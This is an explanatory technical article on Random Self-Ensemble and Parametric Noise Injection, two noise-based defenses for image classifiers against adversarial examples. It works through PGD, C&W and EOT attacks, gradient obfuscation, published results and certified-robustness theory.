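# Random Self-Ensemble and Parametric Noise Injection: noise as a defense against adversarial examples

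## Why would adding noise to a classifier stop an attack?

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) proposed Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), a defense for image classifiers, in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*. RSE adds random noise of a hand-picked strength before each convolution layer (a layer that slides small filters over the image), during both training and use, and averages several noisy predictions. Rakin, He and Fan (2018) proposed Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) in *Parametric Noise Injection*. PNI also keeps its noise on during training and use, but it usually adds the noise to the network's weights, learns the noise strength during training, and predicts from a single noisy pass. Both are randomized defenses, which *Faults That Fortify* (2026) sorts by whether the randomness enters the input image, the intermediate features or the parameters.

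RSE and PNI defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why very small alterations can be enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. No single pixel changes visibly, but the change in the sum grows with the number of pixels, and even a small color image holds thousands of values. Goodfellow et al. argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

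### Limits, attacks and adversarial training

An attack only counts if the alteration stays small, so every test needs a measure of size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the two relevant here. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 distance, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8 of the original levels, about 3% of the range. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 color images in ten classes, changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.7.

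Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can only establish an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack gives a bound too loose to be useful.

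Most attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss, the list of numbers that describes how quickly the error would grow if each pixel value rose a little. These are white-box attacks: the attacker knows the model's structure, its weights and its defense. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and his co-authors, which takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign at every pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps:

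$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here f is the classifier, y the correct label, L the loss and α the step size. The projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Because the formula uses only the sign of the gradient, a pixel with a small gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for PGD as the standard test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different altered images but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their networks contained no noise, though, so the experiment does not show that PGD works equally well when the gradient changes from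 one computation to the next.

The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack drops the fixed limit and looks for the smallest change that causes an error. In its L2 form it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$$

where δ is the change and g is a penalty that stays positive until the model makes the desired mistake. The constant c sets the balance. With a small c the attack keeps the change tiny and often fails; with a large c it succeeds but spends more distortion than it needs. When Carlini and Wagner varied c on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, so they search for the smallest value that works on each image. Anyone who instead fixes c in advance is choosing how hard the attack tries.

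On the defending side, the main method is adversarial training: the model trains on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximization is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimization adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the examples the attack finds. In the original experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46% robust accuracy against the strongest attacks tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hiding gradients. Its new attacks broke six of those seven completely. Adversarial training was one of the two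 defenses that did not rely on hiding gradients, so it is the baseline that a noise defense has to beat.

### A sturdier model or a weaker attack

A noisy classifier can score well under PGD either because the network is robust or because the attack is too weak. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) makes this point about a related method.

Noise can make a network harder to fool by changing what it learns. Training a model to classify correctly despite noise in its inputs and internal values discourages sharp jumps, where a small change to the input flips the answer. The Lipschitz constant measures this sharpness as the largest ratio between a change in the loss and the change in the input that caused it. Liu and colleagues argue that training with noise layers, which add freshly drawn noise to whatever passes through them, amounts to penalizing this constant. If they are right, fewer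 adversarial examples exist within the allowed perturbation size, so even a stronger attack has fewer to find.

Earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues gives reason for caution about how large this benefit can be. They noted that zero-mean noise pushes up as often as down, so its expected effect on a weighted sum is zero, and training on it seldom exposes a model to the coordinated push an attacker would choose. In their test on handwritten digits, a network trained with random noise of the attack's own size on each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network with no defense and 17.9% after adversarial training. RSE and PNI add noise deeper in the network and keep it on at prediction time, so the result does not carry over directly, but it makes a large gain from noisy training alone somewhat surprising.

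The other explanation is that the noise makes the attacker's gradients unreliable. When a model draws new noise on every pass, its input gradient changes even if the image stays the same. Athalye and colleagues call these stochastic gradients and class them as a form of gradient obfuscation, in which a defense hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Even a white-box attacker has this problem, because they know the distribution of the noise but not the particular draws the model will make at test time. Liu and colleagues present the effect as a benefit of RSE, stating that its test-time noise serves partly to perturb the gradient and so fool gradient-based attacks.

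*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) derives both effects from one condition for an attack to fail. Measured robustness rises when the expected gradient is shorter or when the gradient varies more from draw to draw. A short expected gradient leaves an attacker little to exploit, even if they measure it accurately. High variance makes the gradient harder to measure, but an attacker can reduce this effect by using more computation to estimate it.

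### Averaging the gradient

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is the usual way to spend it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, invented it for a different purpose, to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles and in varied lighting. Their best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The method optimizes the average outcome over many random transformations, and it works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate by sampling. Noise inside a classifier is one more random transformation. If z stands for the noise, an attacker using EOT draws it T times before each PGD step and follows the sign of

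$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_x L(f(x, z_t), y)$$

which is the form that Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, use for testing PNI.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over T independent noise draws, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and shrinks the random error by a factor of √T. This gives the attacker a more accurate gradient estimate but doesn't undo any smoothing of the function from training. If accuracy drops when the attack uses EOT, the lost accuracy was due to the weakness of the earlier attack. Any accuracy that remains is evidence of a more robust model, although a stronger attack might lower it.

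The right value of T has to be found by experiment. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that, on another randomized defense, going from 5 to 20 draws per step lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 percentage points at a limit of 1/255 and by about 19 points at limits of 4/255 to 8/255. Going from 10 draws to 20 accounted for 6.34 points of the drop at 8/255, so a tester who stopped at 10 would have overstated the defense's strength. Däubener and Fischer explain that more draws never remove the effect of randomness entirely, because the attacker optimizes against one set of draws and the model classifies with another.

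### Five warning signs

EOT costs T times as much computation as a plain attack. Before it became routine, many researchers relied on a cheaper set of checks from Athalye and colleagues, who list five behaviors that suggest a defense is obfuscating gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. Iteration should only help, so the iterative attack has probably become stuck.
2. Black-box attacks, which do without the model's own gradients, do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
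3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail to reach 100% success. An attacker who may change anything should always win.
4. Random search within the limit finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
5. Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the attack's success.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses these checks. It tests a randomized classifier, whose accuracy is 76.63% under a white-box attack that averages over the noise and 81.81% under a black-box attack. The white-box attack is stronger, as it should be if the gradients are informative.

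Athalye and colleagues warned that the five behaviors may not cover every case of masked gradients. Stochastic gradients are a reason to take this warning seriously, because noise can weaken an attack without disabling it.

### One pixel, worked through

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the true loss gradient at one pixel is positive and equal to 0.2 times the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in a single noisy draw. That draw has the correct sign with probability Φ(0.2) ≈ 0.58, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging 25 draws cuts the noise's standard deviation to a fifth, so the ratio rises to 1 and the probability to Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

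Now run PGD with steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. The pixel can occupy nine positions, from −8/255 to +8/255 in steps of 2/255. At each step it moves up with probability p and down with probability 1−p, and at either end clipping cancels any outward move. This is a random walk, and in the long run the upward traffic between two neighboring positions must equal the downward traffic. If w is the share of time the pixel spends at position i, then

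$$w_i \, p = w_{i+1}(1-p)$$

so each position gets p/(1−p) times the weight of the one below it.

With single draws, the ratio is about 1.38. The pixel is at the upper limit 29% of the time and on the wrong side of its starting value about 15% of the time, and its mean displacement is about 3.8/255. With 25 draws, the ratio is about 5.3, the pixel is at the upper limit 81% of the time, and its mean displacement is about 7.5/255. If the loss is roughly linear in displacement, the single-draw attack does 47% of the damage possible at this pixel, and the averaged attack does 94%.

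The plain attack runs at less than half strength in this example, yet it would not trigger the warning signs that the example can test. A single FGSM step of 8/255 moves the pixel only 1.3/255 on average, so iteration still helps. Doubling the limit raises PGD's mean displacement to about 10.8/255, and with no limit the pixel would keep drifting upward.

Taking more steps of the same size does not close the gap either, so it does not replace averaging. The mean displacement settles after a few dozen steps. The pixel then keeps moving among the same nine positions with the same probabilities, whether the attacker stops at step 100 or step 10,000.

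With a smaller step size of 0.5/255, the pixel has 33 positions, and single draws take it to a mean of about 6.7/255 in roughly 100 steps, because the successive small moves average out the noise. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found the same in practice. They revisited five randomized defenses that earlier researchers had broken with EOT, switched off the averaging, retuned the number of steps and the step size, and still reached success rates of at least 96%. Averaging was more effective against heavy noise. On one defense that adds strong Gaussian noise to the image, 100 steps with 10 draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time, against 34.8% for the same total number of draws spread over 1,000 steps. Rakin and colleagues argue for PNI partly because they expect that more attack steps would eventually break a defense that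 depended on stochastic gradients, but at a fixed step size the random walk doesn't support that expectation.

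## How does Random Self-Ensemble work, and what did its tests show?

The noise layers in Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) add independent Gaussian noise to each value that enters a convolution. The conference version of the paper uses a standard deviation of 0.2 for the image and 0.1 inside the network, while an earlier version lists 0.4 for the image with the same CIFAR-10 network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 corresponds to 51 of the 255 levels, far more than the 8 levels by which an attacker can change each pixel in a typical test.

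Training is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with the noise switched on. Each step takes a training image, draws fresh noise for every noise layer, computes the gradient of the loss through the noisy network and updates the weights w. To classify a new image x, RSE runs it through the network n times with fresh noise ε each time, adds up the class probabilities and picks the class k with the largest total:

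$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[f_{\epsilon_j}(w, x)\big]_k$$

Every noise draw turns the network into a slightly different one, so the method counts as an ensemble. Liu and colleagues point out that storing 100 separate copies of AlexNet, an image classifier, would take 24 gigabytes, whereas RSE stores a single set of weights. However, n passes take n times as much computation as one. Clean accuracy leveled off at about ten passes, but the main tests used 50.

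### Two arguments from theory

Training lowers the average loss of the individual noisy networks, while prediction uses their averaged output. Liu and colleagues connect the two with Jensen's inequality. Because the negative logarithm is a convex function,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[-\log f_\epsilon(w,x)_y\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[f_\epsilon(w,x)_y\big]$$

The left side is the loss that training reduces, and the right side is the loss of the averaged model on the correct class y. If two noisy passes assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class, their mean loss is 0.40, but the loss of the averaged probability, 0.7, is 0.36.

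The inequality holds for any image, including an adversarial one, but training reduces the left side only on clean images. On an adversarial example the left side can be large, so the loss on the right can be large too. The argument explains why RSE keeps good accuracy on clean images but doesn't show that it is robust.

The second argument does concern robustness. Liu and colleagues expand the loss around zero noise. The first-order term averages to zero because the noise has zero mean, which leaves

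$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\ell(f_\epsilon)\big] \approx \ell(f_0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2_\epsilon\, \ell(f_0)\big)$$

The Hessian ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives, and its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, measures total curvature. (The earlier version mistakenly has a squared matrix norm in place of the trace.) So training with a little noise is roughly the same as training without noise but with a penalty on curvature. Liu and colleagues then assume that the loss is convex, so the trace bounds the largest entry of the Hessian, and equate the result with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant.

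That last step doesn't follow in general. A Lipschitz constant limits how steep the loss is, while the Hessian measures how fast the steepness changes. A linear loss can be arbitrarily steep with a Hessian of zero, so the penalty would miss the linear weakness that Goodfellow and his co-authors described. The convexity assumption also matters because, without it, eigenvalues of 100 and −100 would cancel in the trace, leaving a sharply curved loss unpenalized.

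The argument is stronger for the kind of network that RSE uses. Consider a two-class network with logistic loss and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Its score z is piecewise linear in the image, so the loss is convex within each linear piece. For the noise on the image, the trace is p(1−p)‖∇z‖², where p is the probability of the correct class. The squared slope of the loss is (1−p)²‖∇z‖², which is smaller than the trace when p is above one half. Penalizing the trace therefore also limits the slope an attacker would exploit on training images that the network classifies correctly.

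This still doesn't limit the slope at new images. The expansion also assumes small noise, and RSE's noise isn't small. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of an image's 3,072 values has a typical L2 length of about 11, more than six times the largest L2 change an attacker can make with a limit of 8/255 per value.

### Results under the C&W attack

The noise drawn during an attack won't recur at test time, so Liu and colleagues changed the C&W objective to account for the randomness. *ADV-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same first author, describes the approach for random networks generally. The attacker tries to raise the expected loss, as in EOT, but draws the noise only once per iteration. *ADV-BNN* argues that the noise cancels out over many iterations, though the one-pixel example above shows that this depends on the step size.

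The main test used CIFAR-10 and VGG16, a network with 13 convolution layers, at five fixed values of the attack constant c. The three rival defenses were:

- adversarial retraining on FGSM examples
- defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first
- BReLU, which caps the values inside the network and adds noise of standard deviation 0.05 to the training images

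| Accuracy under C&W attack, by value of c | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 90.00% | 86.06% | 79.44% | 67.19% | 34.75% |
| BReLU with training noise | 75.06% | 47.93% | 30.94% | 20.69% | 13.50% |
| Defensive distillation | 49.88% | 17.69% | 4.56% | 3.13% | 1.44% |
| FGSM retraining | 27.00% | 9.81% | 4.13% | 3.69% | 1.44% |
| No defense | 30.38% | 8.93% | 5.06% | 3.56% | 2.19% |

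RSE led by 38 points at c = 0.03 and by 21 at c = 0.2. Only the other method trained with noise came close.

The other defenses in the table were weak, though. Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation with this attack. The retrained network was no better than an undefended one, perhaps because it was trained on perturbations of 0.1 to 0.3 per pixel, or 25 to 77 levels, and resisting those is very different from resisting small changes. The table omits PGD adversarial training. When Liu and colleagues compared RSE with it, adversarial training was slightly more robust but about ten times slower to train, since every weight update requires a multi-step attack.

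Fixing c also makes the percentages hard to interpret, because the same c produces different amounts of distortion on different networks. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the distortion when they re-tested RSE. At c = 0.4, the attack needed an average L2 distortion of 0.63 against RSE and 0.57 against adversarial training. Distortion is the better measure, and by it RSE clearly beats having no defense. At an average distortion of 0.21, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on the undefended VGG16 and about 20% of the time on RSE. But 0.21 is only about an eighth of the maximum L2 distance the 8/255 limit allows.

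Liu and colleagues also went too far in claiming that RSE fully prevents ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates each slope from the difference between two outputs at nearby inputs. They concluded that ZOO would never converge because the two outputs come from different noise draws under RSE, and so differ even when the inputs are practically identical. But averaged over the noise, the difference still gives the slope of the averaged model. Each estimate is very noisy, but an attacker can improve it by repeating the query or spacing the two inputs further apart.

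### Which parts of the method matter?

The network has to be trained with noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise layers to a network that had been trained without them, clean accuracy fell to about 20%, even with averaging. A network trained with noise but run without it at prediction time was less accurate than RSE under the weaker attacks. That comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from averaging and how much from test-time noise disrupting the attacker's gradients, because removing the noise removes both effects.

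Dziedzic and Krishnan, who call RSE "RobustNet", tested where to put the noise. Adding noise before every convolution gave more robustness than adding it only to the inner layers or only to the image, even when they raised the image noise from 0.2 to 0.3. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise performed about equally well.

Averaging fifty passes beat a single pass by about 8 percentage points when c was below 0.4, but did worse than a single pass once c exceeded 1.0, where the average distortion was above 0.93. Liu and colleagues suspected that by then most noisy passes were wrong, so a single pass was more likely to be right than the group. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. If each pass independently picks the correct one of two classes with probability 0.6, a majority of 51 passes is correct about 93% of the time, but this falls to 7% if the attack lowers the single-pass probability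 to 0.4. Dziedzic and Krishnan saw the same reversal and argued against using ensembles for robustness at all. That seems too sweeping, since averaging does help on every image where the typical pass is still right.

### Weaker results under PGD

RSE looked weaker once other researchers attacked it with PGD. Rakin and colleagues list its accuracy as 87.5% on clean data and 40% under PGD, compared with 87% and 46.1% for adversarial training, and call it poor against strong PGD attacks. The RSE figures are for a ResNeXt network and the adversarial training figures are for a widened ResNet-20, so some of the six-point gap under PGD may come from the architecture.

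*ADV-BNN* compares the methods on the same VGG network. Adv-BNN learns a probability distribution for each weight while training on adversarial examples. With a PGD limit of 0.035, just under 9/255, Liu and colleagues measured 45.4% accuracy for Adv-BNN and 31.1% for adversarial training. They also reported that Adv-BNN beat RSE by about 14 points, which puts RSE at roughly 31%. RSE therefore roughly matched adversarial training without using adversarial examples in training, but its accuracy was far below the 86% in the headline C&W result.

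In Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests on ResNet-20, adversarial training did better than RSE under PGD but worse under C&W. One likely reason is that adversarial training uses PGD examples with an L-infinity limit, whereas the C&W attack minimizes L2 distance. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, which suits it to L2 changes. Adding RSE's noise layers to adversarial training improved on adversarial training alone under both attacks.

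### What can be proved about noise?

A better attack could overturn all of this evidence. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, observed that RSE and PNI came without formal justification for their noise, and derived limits that hold against any attack. Suppose an allowed change to the image can move the values at some layer by an L2 distance of at most Δ, the sensitivity of the layers up to that point. If that layer then adds Gaussian noise with variance σ², the network's output distributions for the original and altered images differ by a Rényi divergence of at most

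$$D = \frac{\lambda\,\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Rényi divergence measures how easy it is to tell two distributions apart, and the parameter λ sets which version of it applies. The formula doesn't include the layers after the noise, because further processing cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart.

Pinot and colleagues then prove that no attack can reduce accuracy by more than 1 − e^(−D)·E[e^(−H)], where H is the entropy of the noisy prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. For RSE's noise on the image, Δ is the L2 size of the attack. With λ = 1, an attack of size 0.21 gives a D of 0.55, so the upper limit on the accuracy loss is at least 42 percentage points. An attack of size 1.7 gives a D of about 36, which puts the limit so close to 100 points that the theorem guarantees essentially nothing.

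The inner noise layers improve this guarantee only if something also limits the sensitivity of the layers before them, and RSE sets no such limit. Its inner noise stays at 0.1 however large the internal values become, so a network could in principle learn values large enough to make the noise negligible.

Pinot and colleagues also report that noise on the image alone gave 58.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for adversarial training, with 80 draws averaged at each step. Their attack was probably too weak to support that comparison, because it left an undefended network with 38.4% accuracy, whereas PGD reduced the accuracy of Rakin and colleagues' undefended networks to zero.

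*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, a defense that adds a noise layer whose strength scales with the sensitivity of the layers before it. Differential privacy, a theory originally about hiding one person's record in a database, then limits how much a small change to the image can shift the average output. Averaging over many draws of the noise gives both a prediction and a certificate, which guarantees that no change below a stated size can alter that prediction.

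Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a sharper guarantee for noise added to the image. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g that returns the class f chooses most often under Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

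If f picks the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, the prediction of g cannot change within an L2 radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and the radius is the distance at which even that classifier would still give the top class at least as often as the runner-up. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing with σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and certified 49% of test images as correct within a radius of 0.5. Certifying larger radii takes more noise and costs accuracy. At a radius of 3, the best model certified 12% and had 44% clean accuracy.

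Cohen and colleagues list RSE among similar techniques that came without guarantees. Their theorem could cover much of RSE because it allows f to be random. The noise on the image would be ε, and the rest of the network, including its inner noise, would be f. RSE averages probabilities, whereas smoothing counts votes, but a later generalization also handles averaged scores. The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so a certificate needs a high-confidence lower bound estimated from samples. RSE as published uses the average of its passes without computing such a bound.

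Ten passes are enough for RSE's clean accuracy but far too few for a certificate. If all ten agree, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is only 0.501, and the certified radius with σ = 0.2 is practically zero. If all 50 of 50 passes agree, the bound rises to 0.87 and the radius to about 0.23. To certify the full distance of 1.7 that an attacker can reach under the 8/255 limit, the network would have to err less than once in 10¹⁷ noisy passes.

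## How does Parametric Noise Injection learn its noise, and why did its authors think the gain was real?

Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) replaces RSE's hand-picked noise strength with a learned one. Rakin and colleagues define the method for any group of values in a network. The group can be the input image, the values passed between layers or, by default, the weights of one layer:

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

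Here v_i is one value in the group, η_i is a fresh random draw, and σ is the standard deviation of the group. The learned number α sets the size of the noise relative to σ, so an α of 0.25 means noise a quarter as large as the typical variation among the layer's weights. By default each layer has one α.

An RSE network could make its noise negligible by increasing its internal values. A PNI network can't do the same by increasing its weights, because its noise scales with their spread. But training can still remove the noise by lowering α.

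PNI uses a single noisy pass instead of averaging several as RSE does, so a prediction takes about as much computation as one from an ordinary network. But an attacker who fails can try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if a random classifier gets an altered image right with probability p, it gets it right N times in a row with probability p^N. At p = 0.9, the classifier has a 35% chance of being right on all ten of ten attempts. Rakin and colleagues report that PNI's accuracy varies by only about 0.1 points between trials, but that figure is for the whole test set and doesn't show how often the answer for a single image changes.

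### How training sets the noise level

Each training step treats the noise it has drawn as a constant, which makes the gradient for α simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \eta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{v}_i}$$

Every α starts at 0.25, and gradient descent updates it along with the weights. Rakin and colleagues exempt α from weight decay, a routine technique that pulls parameters towards zero, because it would shrink the noise.

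The noise tends to shrink anyway. For a smooth loss, averaging the gradient over the Gaussian noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\Big] = \alpha\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla^2 L)\big]$$

where the trace is again the total curvature, this time with respect to the layer's values. If the average curvature is positive, gradient descent keeps lowering α. An RSE network can't change its noise, so it has to become less curved to lower its loss. A PNI network can turn the noise down instead.

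When Rakin and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small 20-layer classifier, only on clean CIFAR-10 images, α ended at 0.009 or less in every layer. PGD then reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

They therefore combined PNI with adversarial training, weighting clean images x and adversarial examples x̂ equally:

$$L_{\text{total}} = 0.5\,L(x) + 0.5\,L(\hat{x})$$

Rakin and colleagues expect training with this loss to settle on a moderate noise level, because too much noise hurts accuracy on both clean and adversarial images and too little has no regularizing effect. The formula for the average gradient implies that α can settle above zero only where positive curvature on some training examples cancels negative curvature on others. This balance doesn't measure robustness, so a large learned α is not in itself evidence that the noise helps.

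In ResNet-20, most of the noise disappeared even with adversarial training. The first five layers ended with α values of 0.146, 0.081, 0.049, 0.097 and 0.771, and none of the other fifteen exceeded 0.033. Only the fifth layer, which holds 2,304 weights (less than 1% of the network's total), finished above its starting value of 0.25.

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, argue that adversarial training only partly solves the problem. They found that PNI's average noise level on a larger ResNet fell close to zero as training went on, so the result depends on when training stops. Their method adds a term to the loss that rewards larger noise and sets a minimum noise level.

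Rakin and colleagues also tried leaving the noise out when generating the adversarial examples for training. Clean accuracy fell to 71% and PGD accuracy to 18%, and they concluded that the noise has to be on both when generating the examples and when training on them. But in that run one layer's α had reached 5.856 without converging. Noise almost six times the spread of a layer's weights could ruin accuracy by itself, so we can learn little from this run about why the noise needs to be on during the attack.

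### Results with the noise on and off

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and a 7-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. ResNet-20 kept 39.1% accuracy with adversarial training alone and 45.9% with PNI. When Rakin and colleagues switched off the noise in the same trained PNI network, its accuracy dropped to 31.5%, below that of adversarial training alone.

They repeated the comparison on six more networks, three deeper and three wider. In the table, "baseline" means adversarial training without PNI, and "on" and "off" indicate whether PNI's noise was active at test time.

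| Network | Clean, baseline | Clean, on | Clean, off | PGD, baseline | PGD, on | PGD, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-32 | 85.6% | 85.9% | 86.4% | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 85.9% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 86.5% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5× width | 85.8% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
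| ResNet-20, 2× width | 86.3% | 86.2% | 86.8% | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-20, 4× width | 87.5% | 87.7% | 88.1% | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

PNI beat the baseline under PGD on all seven networks, by 1.4 to 7.7 points. With the noise off, it fell below the baseline on all of them except ResNet-56. If PNI had worked mainly by training more robust weights, those weights should have kept at least part of their advantage without the noise.

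The clean accuracies support the same conclusion. With the noise off, the PNI networks were more accurate than the baseline on clean images in all seven cases, but usually less robust. We would expect this pattern from adversarial training with a weaker attack. PNI's noise may have weakened the PGD attack during training as well as at test time, so the network learned from easier adversarial examples. This explanation accounts for both results, although the tests were not designed to check it.

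Rakin and colleagues compared six variants of ResNet-20 with noise in different locations. Noise on the weights gave the highest PGD accuracy while it was on and the lowest once it was off. Noise on the input image gave the lowest accuracy while on (43.3%) and the highest once off (34.9%). With their noise off, all six variants fell below the 39.1% baseline. Rakin and colleagues say they can't fully explain why weight noise did best. They suggest that it regularizes each connection separately, whereas noise on a layer's output acts on whole units.

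None of this proves that the gain was an illusion. The weights were trained with noise, so removing it tests the network under a condition that was absent from training. The network still classifies clean images well without noise, but it could still depend on the noise to resist adversarial ones. Switching off the noise also gives the attacker a stable gradient and changes the classifier under attack at the same time.

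A cleaner test would be to draw the noise once and keep it fixed during both the attack and the prediction. This would give the attacker a stable gradient while the network still had the kind of noise it trained with. Lucas and colleagues did this with three other randomized defenses. Randomized smoothing was equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once it combined about five noisy copies of the image. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a generative model, kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise.

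A fixed-noise test could underrate PNI, though, because the attacker would know the exact noise the model will use. Averaging over many draws avoids this, since the attacker still has to fool a draw they haven't seen.

### Other attacks

The C&W results were mixed. On the 4×-wide ResNet-20, the average L2 distortion needed to fool the network was 1.97 for adversarial training and 1.95 for PNI. On the larger ResNet-18, it was 2.39 for adversarial training and 2.62 for PNI. An earlier version of the paper cautions that a larger distance can mean either a more robust network or a failed attack, but the conference version leaves out the possibility of a failed attack.

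That warning matters here because the attack took only ten gradient steps, with a learning rate of 0.0005. Ten steps can change each pixel value by roughly 0.005, which amounts to an L2 distance of about 0.28 across the whole image. The published settings therefore don't explain distances near 2, unless each round of the search for the constant c started from where the last one ended.

Rakin and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples transfer between networks. They trained one ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone and another with PNI, then attacked each with examples made against the other. Under these attacks, accuracy was 75.1% for the PNI network and 75.2% for the other. They took the similar accuracies to mean that PNI's noise barely weakens PGD, since examples made on the noisy network worked about as well as those made on the noiseless one.

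Jeddi and colleagues' transfer tests suggest that this depends on the network. They also found a near-tie on ResNet-18, but on ResNet-20 the ordinary network kept 63.0% accuracy on PGD examples made against the PNI network, while the PNI network kept 58.3% on examples made against the ordinary network. The examples made against the PNI network were less effective, as expected if the noise disrupts PGD, though differences in how the two networks respond to transferred examples could also contribute.

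Against the black-box attack ZOO, PNI looked stronger. The attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 test images with adversarial training alone and on 57.7% with PNI on the weights. Adding noise to the layer outputs as well lowered this to 50%. As with RSE, though, the noise disrupts ZOO's gradient estimates even if the underlying classifier is no more robust.

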